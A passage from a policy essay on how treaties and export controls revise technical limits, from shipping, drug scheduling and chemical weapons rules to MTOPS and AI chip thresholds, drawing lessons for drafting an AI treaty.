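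The adjourned session was due to resume on 4 December 2026, but the regular committee met that day instead. It approved an outline for a different package without voting on the framework. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the new package replaces two sets of emissions targets with a single set that would split at an unspecified later date. It would also let companies comply by investing in projects from which they could profit. The EU, China, Brazil and most other parties had supported the original. In *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), the World Resources Institute blames a handful of countries for the deadlock.

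The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote. He argued that a split would complicate the later work on guidelines and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Negotiators will take up a new legal text in April 2027. The rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

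The sulphur limit and the framework were both fuel measures proposed as amendments to the same annex. The sulphur rule lowered an existing number, with more than a decade's notice. The framework would have created a charge and a fund, which made it a new kind of obligation, like the HFC controls in the ozone treaty. That explains only part of the difference in outcome, because the United States also put far more effort into stopping the framework. An AI limit that threatened a leading company's next model could provoke as much resistance, even if it changed only one number.

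### Scheduling drugs by vote

The UN drug conventions come closest to a continuously updated list of banned technologies. Under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, a party or the World Health Organization (WHO) can start the process by notifying the UN Secretary-General about a substance. A WHO expert committee then assesses whether it causes dependence and harm and whether it has medical uses. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, must accept the medical and scientific findings, but it may also weigh economic, social and legal factors. Adding a substance requires the votes of two-thirds of the Commission's members.

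The decision takes effect for all parties 180 days after the UN communicates it. A party can declare within that time that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls, but it must still apply a minimum set. It can also appeal to the UN's Economic and Social Council, but the decision remains in force during the appeal. More than 180 states are parties to the convention, so most have no vote on any given substance.

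Under the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, which covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can change the schedules by a simple majority of members present and voting. In December 2020 it removed cannabis from the strictest schedule by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. An amendment that needed ratification would have had little chance with opinion so evenly split.

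Even so, chemists produce new drugs faster than the Commission can list them. By the mid-2020s, governments had reported more than 1,200 new psychoactive substances to the UN's early-warning system. Many are slightly altered versions of controlled drugs. The Commission has typically listed about ten or fewer a year. The WHO committee usually meets in the autumn and the Commission votes in March, so a substance that promptly reaches the committee comes under control roughly a year later. By then, a manufacturer may have switched to another.

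The comparison makes the system look worse than it is, because many new substances disappear from the market within a year or two and the WHO concentrates on those that persist and do serious harm. But controlling one drug can push manufacturers towards another. China controlled all fentanyl-related substances as a class from May 2019, and nitazenes, a different group of synthetic opioids, then became more common in several countries. Developers subject to a list of banned AI techniques would have a similar incentive to switch, and they could change a training method more easily than a chemist can find a new drug and a way to make it.

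The 1961 convention partly addresses the delay by letting the Commission ask parties to apply the treaty's full controls provisionally while the WHO is still assessing a substance. An AI body with this power could suspend use of a new technique for some months, then confirm or lift the restriction once it had evidence. This would shorten the time a dangerous method remained legal, but would also halt some harmless ones.

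### Expiry dates and review conferences

Drafters can also write an end date into a rule, so that states have to reconsider it. The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 banned launching projectiles and explosives from balloons, "or by other new methods of similar nature", for five years. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, had argued for the time limit. Bombing from balloons was then too inaccurate to be of much military use and was likely to kill bystanders, but he thought better aircraft might make it precise enough to shorten wars.

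The ban lapsed in 1905. States renewed it in 1907, to last until the end of a third peace conference, which was due several years later but never met because of the First World War. By 1907 powered aeroplanes existed, and France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan declined to sign. Italian airmen dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911. The wording did not need updating, since "other new methods" plainly covers aeroplanes. But the expiry date allowed any government to leave just as the technology was becoming useful.

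A review conference carries less risk, because the old rule continues if the meeting fails, but it also achieves less. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention hold one every five years, and the 2018 and 2023 conferences both ended without an agreed final report. These meetings can draw attention to an outdated definition, but the parties still have to change it through the ordinary or the fast amendment procedure.

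### What an AI treaty could borrow

The times below run from the formal proposal to entry into force.

| Procedure | Typical time | Who can block it | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention: annex change | About 12 months if nobody objects; 20 for the Novichok agents | After an objection, more than a third of those voting at the conference | The convention's articles and the rules for challenge inspections |
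| Montreal Protocol: adjustment | About 14 months | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | The list of controlled gases |
| Montreal Protocol: amendment | More than 9 years for HFCs | More than a third of those voting; any state can also keep itself out | The duties of parties that do not ratify |
| Shipping: tacit acceptance | About 2 to 3 years | More than a third of those voting; after adoption, about a third of parties or half of world tonnage | The main articles, and the duties of parties that object |
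| Drugs: scheduling under the 1971 convention | 1 to 2 years | More than a third of the Commission's members | The controls that go with each schedule |

The ozone adjustment is the best model for a compute threshold. It was designed to change numbers, it follows regular expert assessments, and it binds the states that lose the vote, so state C could not keep the old limit. But the adjustment takes 14 months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, it falls by a factor of 3.6 in that time; at a factor of 10 a year, it falls by a factor of about 15. Parties that wanted a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at today's efficiency would have to vote for about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP in the first case and 7 × 10²² in the second, just for the limit to be right on the day it took effect.

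The parties could avoid some of these votes by copying another feature of the ozone rules, which set out years of reductions in advance. An AI treaty might divide its limit by 3 every January, and the parties would vote only when the estimate of algorithmic progress changed. A fixed timetable would be riskier for AI than it was for CFCs, because a chemical plant's output in 1994 was known, while published estimates of yearly algorithmic progress differ by a factor of ten or more.

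For a list of AI techniques, the chemical and drug procedures are more useful, because both can add new entries without ratification. Entries could cover families of methods, as the chemical Schedules cover families of chemicals. The drug conventions also let an expert body start the process, which seems worth copying. In the Novichok case, states waited seven months after a public attack to use a fast procedure they already had, and an AI company is unlikely to reveal a new technique so publicly. No such list would stay complete, so it would work better as a trigger for declarations and inspections than as the sole definition of what a treaty bans.

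The treaty would also have to state which changes count as technical. Including a teacher model's training in a student model's total can raise that total a hundredfold, so a state could argue that a new counting rule is a new obligation and requires ratification. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the full conference settles such disputes when it decides on a contested proposal. The shipping talks had no comparable ruling on whether compulsory payments belonged in Annex VI, and the dispute became another obstacle in the talks.

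Domestic law may limit even a procedure that binds every party. In 2006 an American appeals court held that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide was not law that American courts could enforce, partly because treating it as law would raise doubts about giving lawmaking power to an international body. The case did not concern adjustments, which the Protocol expressly makes binding, but a company facing a newly lowered FLOP limit would have a strong incentive to make the same argument. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the adjustment procedure into the statute that implements the treaty.

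## Broad wording and changing interpretation

Even the fastest of these procedures takes about a year, and nobody can start one until a state notices that the technology has changed. Drafters can avoid some of the delay by choosing words broad enough to cover things nobody has invented yet. The treaty then needs no new text when a new chemical, germ or training method appears, although the parties still have to agree that the old text applies to it.

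### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes, regardless of its method of production. Such a chemical is a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

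A water company can therefore store tonnes of chlorine, but an army breaks the convention if it drops chlorine on a town, even though chlorine has never been on a Schedule.

The rule also covers new substances. The nerve agent that poisoned Alexei Navalny in 2020 was not on any Schedule either, but it can kill by its action on the nervous system, so it is a toxic chemical. Poisoning a politician is not a permitted purpose, so the agent counted as a chemical weapon without any amendment to the treaty. The quantity test helps when the purpose is in doubt, because a laboratory could plausibly need a few milligrams of a nerve agent to test an antidote, but not a barrel.

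### Biological weapons and new science

States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, six months before the first paper on recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms). Article I still covers genetically engineered microbes, because it applies to biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" if their types and quantities have no peaceful justification (text reproduced by the Acronym Institute). It also covers viruses assembled from synthetic DNA, such as the poliovirus that researchers in New York made in 2002, and would cover bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which nobody has yet made.

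The parties confirm this reading at review conferences, usually held every five years. Officials prepare background papers on new science and on what earlier conferences agreed, according to a list published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The conference then tries to adopt a final declaration by consensus. In 1986 the parties declared that Article I applied to developments in genetic engineering and biotechnology. The 2006 conference extended this to all "naturally or artificially created or altered" agents and their components, according to a United Nations document. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, the 1996 conference went further and agreed that using biological weapons violates the convention, although Article I does not mention use.

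These understandings need no ratification, and it matters little if a conference fails to produce one. The review that began in 2001 ended without a final declaration, and Article I continued to apply as before. By contrast, the ozone treaty placed no limit on HFCs until its parties agreed to add them.

Someone still has to track scientific developments, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. The parties decided in 2022 to work towards a mechanism for scientific review. Their working group was still negotiating recommendations in October 2025, when it circulated its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

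### The dispute over law enforcement

When a treaty's wording is broad, much of the argument is about which purposes it permits. In 2001 American newspapers revealed that US agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to study the threat. Officials called the work defensive. Critics replied that Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention allows protective work with germs but makes no such exception for weapons designed to spread them.

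A longer dispute concerned chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as the painkiller fentanyl. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 people. Over 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. The drugs were toxic chemicals under Article II, but the convention makes an exception for law enforcement, which includes ending a siege. Governments disagreed about whether that exception covered only riot control agents such as tear gas, whose effects soon wear off, or stronger drugs as well.

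The convention's annual conference did not address the question directly until December 2021. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) records the conference's decision that using these chemicals as an aerosol is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The conference relied on evidence from the Scientific Advisory Board. A doctor can adjust a patient's dose, but an aerosol spreads unevenly and police need it to work quickly. People also respond differently, so a dose that subdues one person may kill another. The conference described the decision as reflecting current science and asked the board to keep reviewing the subject. The decision does not cover other uses of the chemicals.

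The states parties could not reach consensus, so they voted 85 to 10 in favour, with 33 abstentions, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021). Russia, China and Iran were among the opponents. The Russian news agency TASS reported that Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, said the decision contradicted the convention and did not specify which of about 10,000 substances it covered.

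Even supporters of the decision described its effect differently. A Swiss government press release, *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021), said that it forbade the practice. Quinn's conference summary, *OPCW* (2021), quotes South Korea's delegate as saying that the decision created no obligations and only identified a common understanding.

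The update lag here was 19 years, compared with 20 months for listing the Novichok agents. The convention's wording had always covered fentanyl, but states could not agree on what one of its exceptions meant.

### Later agreement and practice

Whether such a vote changes what a treaty requires depends partly on Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under that article, interpreters must consider any later agreement between the parties about a treaty's meaning, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement. The International Law Commission's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), a study by the UN's expert body on international law, calls both "authentic" evidence of what the parties mean, but says neither is necessarily conclusive because a tribunal must also weigh the text, its context and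 the treaty's purpose.

Practice that shows the agreement of only some parties carries less weight. The International Law Commission treats it as a supplementary aid, which a tribunal may consult but need not. Russia could therefore argue that a contested vote does not establish what all the parties agreed. The decision's supporters could answer that the convention authorises its conference to decide such questions.

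For an AI treaty, the commission's treatment of expert bodies matters more. If a committee of experts announces that a treaty covers some new training method and a government says nothing, the government should not be presumed to have accepted that interpretation. Under the shipping rules, by contrast, a state that fails to object in time is bound. Drafters who want silence to count as acceptance, or a committee's interpretations to be binding, have to write that into the treaty. The former North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, made its intergovernmental commission's interpretations binding on tribunals in investment disputes.

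### Commerce on the San Juan River

Courts sometimes give an old treaty term its modern meaning even though the parties never agreed to the change. International lawyers call this evolutionary interpretation. The leading example is a dispute over tourist boats. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua argued in the International Court of Justice (ICJ) that this covered only boats carrying goods, because "comercio" meant trade in goods in 1858. Costa Rica argued that it also covered passengers, including tourists, and even everyday contact between riverside villages.

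In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the ICJ rejected both readings. The Court first decided that the phrase meant "for the purposes of commerce" rather than "with articles of commerce". It then held that Costa Rica's definition was too broad, because it would cover nearly all navigation and give the words about commerce almost no effect.

Nicaragua's definition of "commerce" was too narrow, even if it was correct for 1858. The Court held that parties must generally be presumed to have intended a term's meaning to evolve if the term is generic, so that they would have known its meaning was likely to change, and the treaty runs for a very long time or is "of continuing duration". "Commerce" is generic because it refers to a class of activity, and the treaty was perpetual. Costa Rica's boats could therefore carry paying tourists, since selling transport is commerce today, but the clause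 did not cover its police boats.

Nicaragua could object that it never consented to this. The Court answered that it was respecting the parties' original intention to use a word whose meaning could change. Judge Leonid Skotnikov, in *Separate opinion of Judge Skotnikov* (2009), found no evidence of such an intention and thought it unlikely that Nicaragua had meant to grant rights over its own river that would expand with the word's meaning. He agreed with the Court that tourists were covered, but based this on the parties' practice. Costa Rican operators had run tourist trips for at least a decade without protest from Nicaragua, and the two countries' tourism ministers had signed an understanding about them in 1994.

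In *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume*, Guillaume (2009) lists five earlier cases in which tribunals kept to a term's original meaning and four in which they let the meaning evolve. He doubts that the Court should have presumed an evolving meaning in this case.

Skotnikov's objection is stronger for an AI treaty, because a broader reading of a term could outlaw something a state's companies already do. His alternative would help little at first, because there would be no decade of accepted practice to rely on for a new training method.

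The Court's two conditions also limit how far evolutionary interpretation could update an AI treaty. "Training" is a generic term, so a tribunal might well extend it to a process that nobody used when the treaty was signed. But it could not read 10²⁴ FLOP as 10²³, however much algorithms had improved. A treaty that expired after five years might fail the duration condition. Meanings can also change in unhelpful ways, as the White House's new use of "super intelligence" shows. Drafters can settle much of this by stating which terms should follow changes in usage and which should keep the meaning they had at signature.

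### Lasers and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to provide for future technology explicitly in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters such missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article III allowed each side a few fixed defences on land. Article V banned the development, testing or deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

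The negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptors, so they added Agreed Statement D. If either side created systems "based on other physical principles", limits on them would be subject to discussion and agreement. The aim was to preserve the rule against deploying anything that Article III did not allow.

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme on missile defence that included lasers in space. Two years later his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such weapons. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, argued for this broad reading, in which "ABM system" meant only the three components listed in 1972, so Article V did not apply to a laser. In the same reading, Statement D applied to lasers but restricted only their deployment. He also argued that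 the negotiators would not have needed Statement D if the rest of the treaty already covered new technologies.

The Soviet government and Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiating team, defended the narrow reading. On this reading, the word "currently" showed that the three components were examples, so anything built to stop long-range missiles was an ABM system, and Article V banned testing it in space. Statement D still had a use, because without it a party might have put a laser at one of the land sites that Article III allowed.

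| Activity | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a missile-defence laser in space | Allowed | Banned |
| Testing one at a fixed site on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deploying one at a fixed site on land | Banned until the parties agree | Banned until the parties agree |

The narrow reading fits the word "currently" better and explains why Statement D refers to Article III. Senator Sam Nunn examined the record in 1987 and concluded that the Senate had approved the treaty on that understanding. The Reagan administration maintained that the broad reading was correct but said it would keep its programme within the narrow one. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

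The negotiators had foreseen the technology, but they did not make clear whether a list of components or techniques is complete or only gives examples, or what a state may do with a new technology while the parties are still discussing it. A government that wanted to test lasers could therefore argue that "subject to discussion" allowed it to go ahead in the meantime. An AI treaty could state both points explicitly.

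### A purpose-based clause for AI

A clause for AI modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention might read:

> Each party undertakes never to develop, acquire, keep or run an AI system that could substantially help anyone cause mass casualties, whatever its design, training method or use of computation. This prohibition does not apply if the developer intends the system only for peaceful or protective purposes and its capabilities, safeguards and availability are consistent with those purposes.

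This clause handles several earlier problems well. It bans a model that an army builds to design nerve agents, whether training took 10²¹ FLOP or 10²⁶. A small compute total doesn't exempt a distilled model, and nobody has to decide how much of its teacher's training to count. The hospitals' model for reading medical scans stays legal above 10²⁴ FLOP because it cannot help anyone kill on a large scale.

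The clause is difficult to apply to general-purpose models. Suppose a company trains a model to write software, answer questions and assist scientists, and declares no more specific purpose than general use. Testers then find that the model can guide a competent biologist through making a dangerous virus. The company can truthfully say that it intended only peaceful uses. If that intention is enough to qualify for the exception, the clause bans almost nothing except systems whose makers admit they were meant for weapons. A tribunal might reject this reading because it leaves the words with almost no effect, which is why the ICJ rejected Costa Rica's reading. But if the exception never covers models without a specific purpose, the clause bans every general-purpose model that knows enough biology to give this kind of help.

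The quantity test settles many such cases for chemicals, but a model has no useful equivalent, because the same file can help one vaccine researcher or a million strangers and copying it costs almost nothing. The sample clause refers to safeguards and availability instead, because a government could reasonably accept a model that only a hundred vetted biologists can use but object to the same model on a public website. However, safeguards and availability can change much faster than a stockpile, since a company can publish a model's parameters in an afternoon.

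Capabilities that nobody predicted cause further trouble. Chemistry has had surprises too, as when the German chemist Gerhard Schrader made the nerve agent tabun in 1936 while looking for insecticides. But a small spill made him and his assistant ill within weeks, and a chemical's toxicity doesn't change from year to year. A model's dangerous ability may emerge only when someone gives it better tools or a larger token budget, long after the developer formed any intention. For harm that nobody intends, a treaty would need a separate rule based on effects, such as a ban on running systems that their operators cannot reliably shut down.

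### Presumptions and indicators

The clause would be easier to apply if the treaty listed warning signs and presumed that a system showing one of them is prohibited until its developer justifies it. The signs might include a high score on a test of weapons-related biology, training data rich in the genomes of dangerous viruses, or post-training that removes a model's refusals to help with weapons. One draft AI agreement already includes a presumption of intent.

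The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a weapons production facility includes equipment for making any chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. This rule sets a numerical threshold but names no chemical, so it applies to substances nobody has made yet. An AI treaty could likewise cap the number of unvetted users for any system with a listed dangerous skill.

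| System | Clause alone | Clause with a presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Model built to design nerve agents | Banned | Banned |
| General-purpose model that scores highly on the biology test | Disputable | Banned until the developer justifies its safeguards and access rules |
| Open-weight model with its refusals removed | Disputable if the developer claims a research purpose | Banned unless the developer can justify the release |
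| Model for reading medical scans, trained above 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed | Allowed |
| Model with a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for | Disputable, once somebody discovers the ability | The same, unless it shows some other warning sign |

The main benefit of a presumption is that it decides what happens during a dispute. During the 19 years that states argued about fentanyl, any government that wanted to use it could cite the law-enforcement exception. Under a presumption, a disputed AI system would stay switched off while the argument continued. That would also keep some harmless and valuable systems off, and a government could abuse the rule to hold back a rival's industry. A deadline for ruling on each justification would limit both problems.

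The treaty would have to specify what counts as a justification. Since a test can miss a dangerous ability, the developer would have to show who has access to the model, which requests it refuses, and whether outsiders have tried to break those safeguards.

The indicators will also go out of date, perhaps as quickly as the benchmark scores described earlier. If the treaty states that its list gives examples only, a dangerous system stays illegal even if outdated indicators make it harder to notice. The parties could update the list through a fast annex procedure without changing the ban.

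## Computing limits that have already been revised

Governments have been revising the computing limits in their rules since the early 1990s. Export controls require a licence to sell certain machines or chips abroad, and the EU's threshold triggers testing and reporting duties. None of these rules bans a training run, but they are the closest precedents for an AI threshold because officials had to pick a number and then decide what to do as computers exceeded it.

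### Supercomputers and MTOPS

The United States restricted exports of powerful computers because they help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. In the 1990s it set the limit in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which is calculated from a machine's design. MTOPS measures speed, whereas the compute thresholds in AI rules measure a total number of operations. In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence, as McLoughlin and Fergusson explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a report for Congress. From 1996 the limits in this table applied to about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India.

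| Date of change | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 | 6,500 and 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 and 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit for civilian buyers stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold over the next two and a half. Over the decade, the limit roughly doubled every year.

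Officials mostly based each limit on the computers that would soon be on the market. In August 2000 the industry expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so the government set the limit at 28,000. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report, describes the general aim as setting limits just above what buyers of concern could easily get from non-American suppliers.

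There is a good case for this, since a licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. But the limit became less and less connected to the danger a computer posed. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a computer of 958 MTOPS, and such a machine was no less useful to a foreign air force once faster ones had appeared. Government researchers had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report justifying the August 2000 increase discussed only 22.

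Congress suspected that presidents were loosening the limits too readily. A law passed in 1997 required exporters to notify the government before selling the faster machines to the countries of concern. The president could raise the notification level only by sending Congress a justification and then waiting 180 days. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000, but the increase the president had just announced was still subject to the 180-day wait. The notification level rose to 28,000 on 28 February 2001 and to 85,000 just 20 days later, on 20 March.

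When officials raised the main limit, they also repeatedly overlooked a clause on reviewing licence applications that referred to computers of 500 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged this in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). A treaty that repeats its threshold in several places could have the same problem.

### When the measure itself expired

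By 2000, people had linked readily available computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a study by Congress's audit office. The limit of 28,000 MTOPS applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could import computers without a licence and link them into a cluster well above the limit. Raising the limit could not fix this. The GAO called the whole system ineffective.

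Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told the GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a single large machine. A treaty limit on individual training runs would have a similar weakness to a limit on individual machines if developers learned to combine the results of several smaller runs.

MTOPS was also becoming a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory or move it between components. Two computers with the same score could differ twofold in real performance. The GAO called the measure "outdated and invalid".

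The government kept using it and, in January 2002, more than doubled the limit to 190,000. It justified the increase by saying that ten named companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO contacted all ten and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Some of the others saw no market for it. The forecast had come from the industry that wanted the higher limit, and the Commerce Department had not done its own formal study. The department replied that its review had been thorough. The State Department accepted several of the criticisms but argued that clustering had made such computers impossible to control anyway.

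A 1995 Stanford study for the government concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. President Bill Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls, partly because they lacked a meaningful standard, but the 1997 law still required them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law. Supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure was better than none, and every proposed replacement had drawbacks. Counting processors, for instance, required agreement on what counted as a processor.

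The replacement, adjusted peak performance, took effect in April 2006. It counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long, which scientific simulations need, and multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors (which apply one instruction to many numbers at once) and by 0.3 for others. The initial limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of weighted operations a second), so a company needed a licence to export a vector machine faster than about 0.83 teraflops or any other machine faster than 2.5.

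The United States proposed the new limit to its partners in April 2005, and they agreed that December. Reaching the proposal had taken ten years, much longer than the formal change.

### AI chips designed to fit the limit

The 2006 formula left out arithmetic on shorter numbers because such arithmetic had inflated the MTOPS scores of cheap processors, which had become good at it for handling sound and video. AI developers later found they could train models with 16-bit and even 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about fifteen times as many 16-bit operations a second as 64-bit ones. The United States therefore needed another measure when it decided in October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips from China.

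The October 2022 rule covered a chip that met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, because it performed 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second (624 × 8 = 4,992) and its connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

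Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but a connection of 400 gigabytes a second. The slower connection made large training runs less efficient, but Chinese companies could legally buy a chip that calculated as fast as the one the government had meant to block. Nvidia later did much the same with the H100.

The government closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the condition about connections. It kept 4,800 as the main limit and added lower limits that depended on performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area. Without the lower limits, a company could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800. The change also covered a gaming card, the RTX 4090, and Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China.

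Nvidia also designed the H20 to fit the new rule. It scored 2,368, just under one of the lower limits, which began at 2,400. The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had faster memory than the H100, which helps more with running a model than with training one. Officials had chosen the measure with training in mind, and a year later reasoning models made running models much more valuable.

Since then, policy has changed the limits more than technology has. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, and by August it had agreed to let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20. A rule issued the next month allowed officials to consider licences for China case by case if a chip scored below 21,000 and met a limit on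 memory speed.

The newest rule also depends on who uses a chip. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one in a foreign data centre. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American-owned buyers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says the rule brings much closer scrutiny of third-party data centres. As chips improve, officials will have to keep deciding how much computing is significant.

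### A limit tied to the best open model

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to the parameters of trained models. The rule would have required a licence to export the parameters of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt, since anyone could already download them. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, even if their training had exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

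The exemption made the rule's scope move automatically. The largest well-known open model at the time, from Meta's Llama 3 family, had taken about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so 10²⁶ was the effective limit. If someone had released a stronger open model, any controlled models weaker than it would have dropped out of the rule without an amendment. The reasoning resembles that behind the MTOPS limits, since there is little point in controlling something that foreigners can get for free.

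The limit would have depended on whoever published the best open model, so a Chinese company could have loosened an American export control by releasing a better one. If a treaty used the same rule, a state could remove a restriction it disliked by publishing a powerful model.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The formal repeal came about a year and a half later, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). Officials therefore never had to decide whether a given closed model was less powerful than an open one. The comparison could have been hard when leading models score within a few points of each other and their ranking depends on the test.

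### The Wassenaar Arrangement after 2022

The governments that approved the 2006 formula were members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that keeps common lists of weapons and sensitive civilian technology. Members change the lists by consensus, and each government then writes the changes into its own export rules. The arrangement is voluntary, so it depends on governments wanting similar controls.

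Governments have sometimes raised their limits before others agreed. In 1993, before the Wassenaar Arrangement existed, the United States raised its computer limit to 2,000 MTOPS under an agreement with Japan, but Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500. When the United States raised its limit to 190,000 in 2002 without Wassenaar's consensus, State Department officials warned that this might make it harder to agree on other controls.

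For 25 years the system nevertheless worked fairly well. Members revised the lists annually and raised the computer limit repeatedly, including in December 2011 (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2012). In December 2021 they raised it from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops because new servers for banks and hospitals would soon exceed the old limit (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions*, 2023). They expected the new limit to last a few years. The American increase took effect in March 2023, 15 months after the agreement.

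Annual revision did not keep every entry current. At the same meeting, members removed a control, unchanged since 1996, on technical data for four manufacturing processes. By then these processes were in common commercial use, including for making golf clubs.

Two months later Russia, which is a member, invaded Ukraine. Most other members soon imposed sanctions on it, and Russia used the consensus rule to block most significant additions to the lists. The members continued to meet, but they could not keep the lists up to date with quantum computers or the newest chipmaking equipment.

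Like-minded Wassenaar members then agreed on controls and each put them into national law. Japan and the Netherlands restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023. Several European countries, Britain and Canada adopted similar controls on quantum computers and other technologies. The United States followed in September 2024 and waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent rules. In 2025 the EU added items to its common list that Wassenaar members had been unable to adopt formally.

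This workaround preserved much of the cooperation, though the national rules took effect on different dates and companies had to check each country's list. It worked because the countries that made the equipment mostly agreed, so they could restrict supply without Russia's consent. This approach would not work for an AI treaty if the state blocking the update was one whose training runs the treaty was meant to limit.

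### The EU's 10²⁵ threshold

The EU chose a much easier procedure for revising its AI threshold. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" that bring extra duties. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, a regulation it writes under powers the original law gives it. The amendment doesn't need ratification, but Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend that by another three.

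The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. In practice the pressure has been to raise it. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first widely known model above the threshold, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Some researchers who favour strict AI rules, including Yoshua Bengio, also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025.

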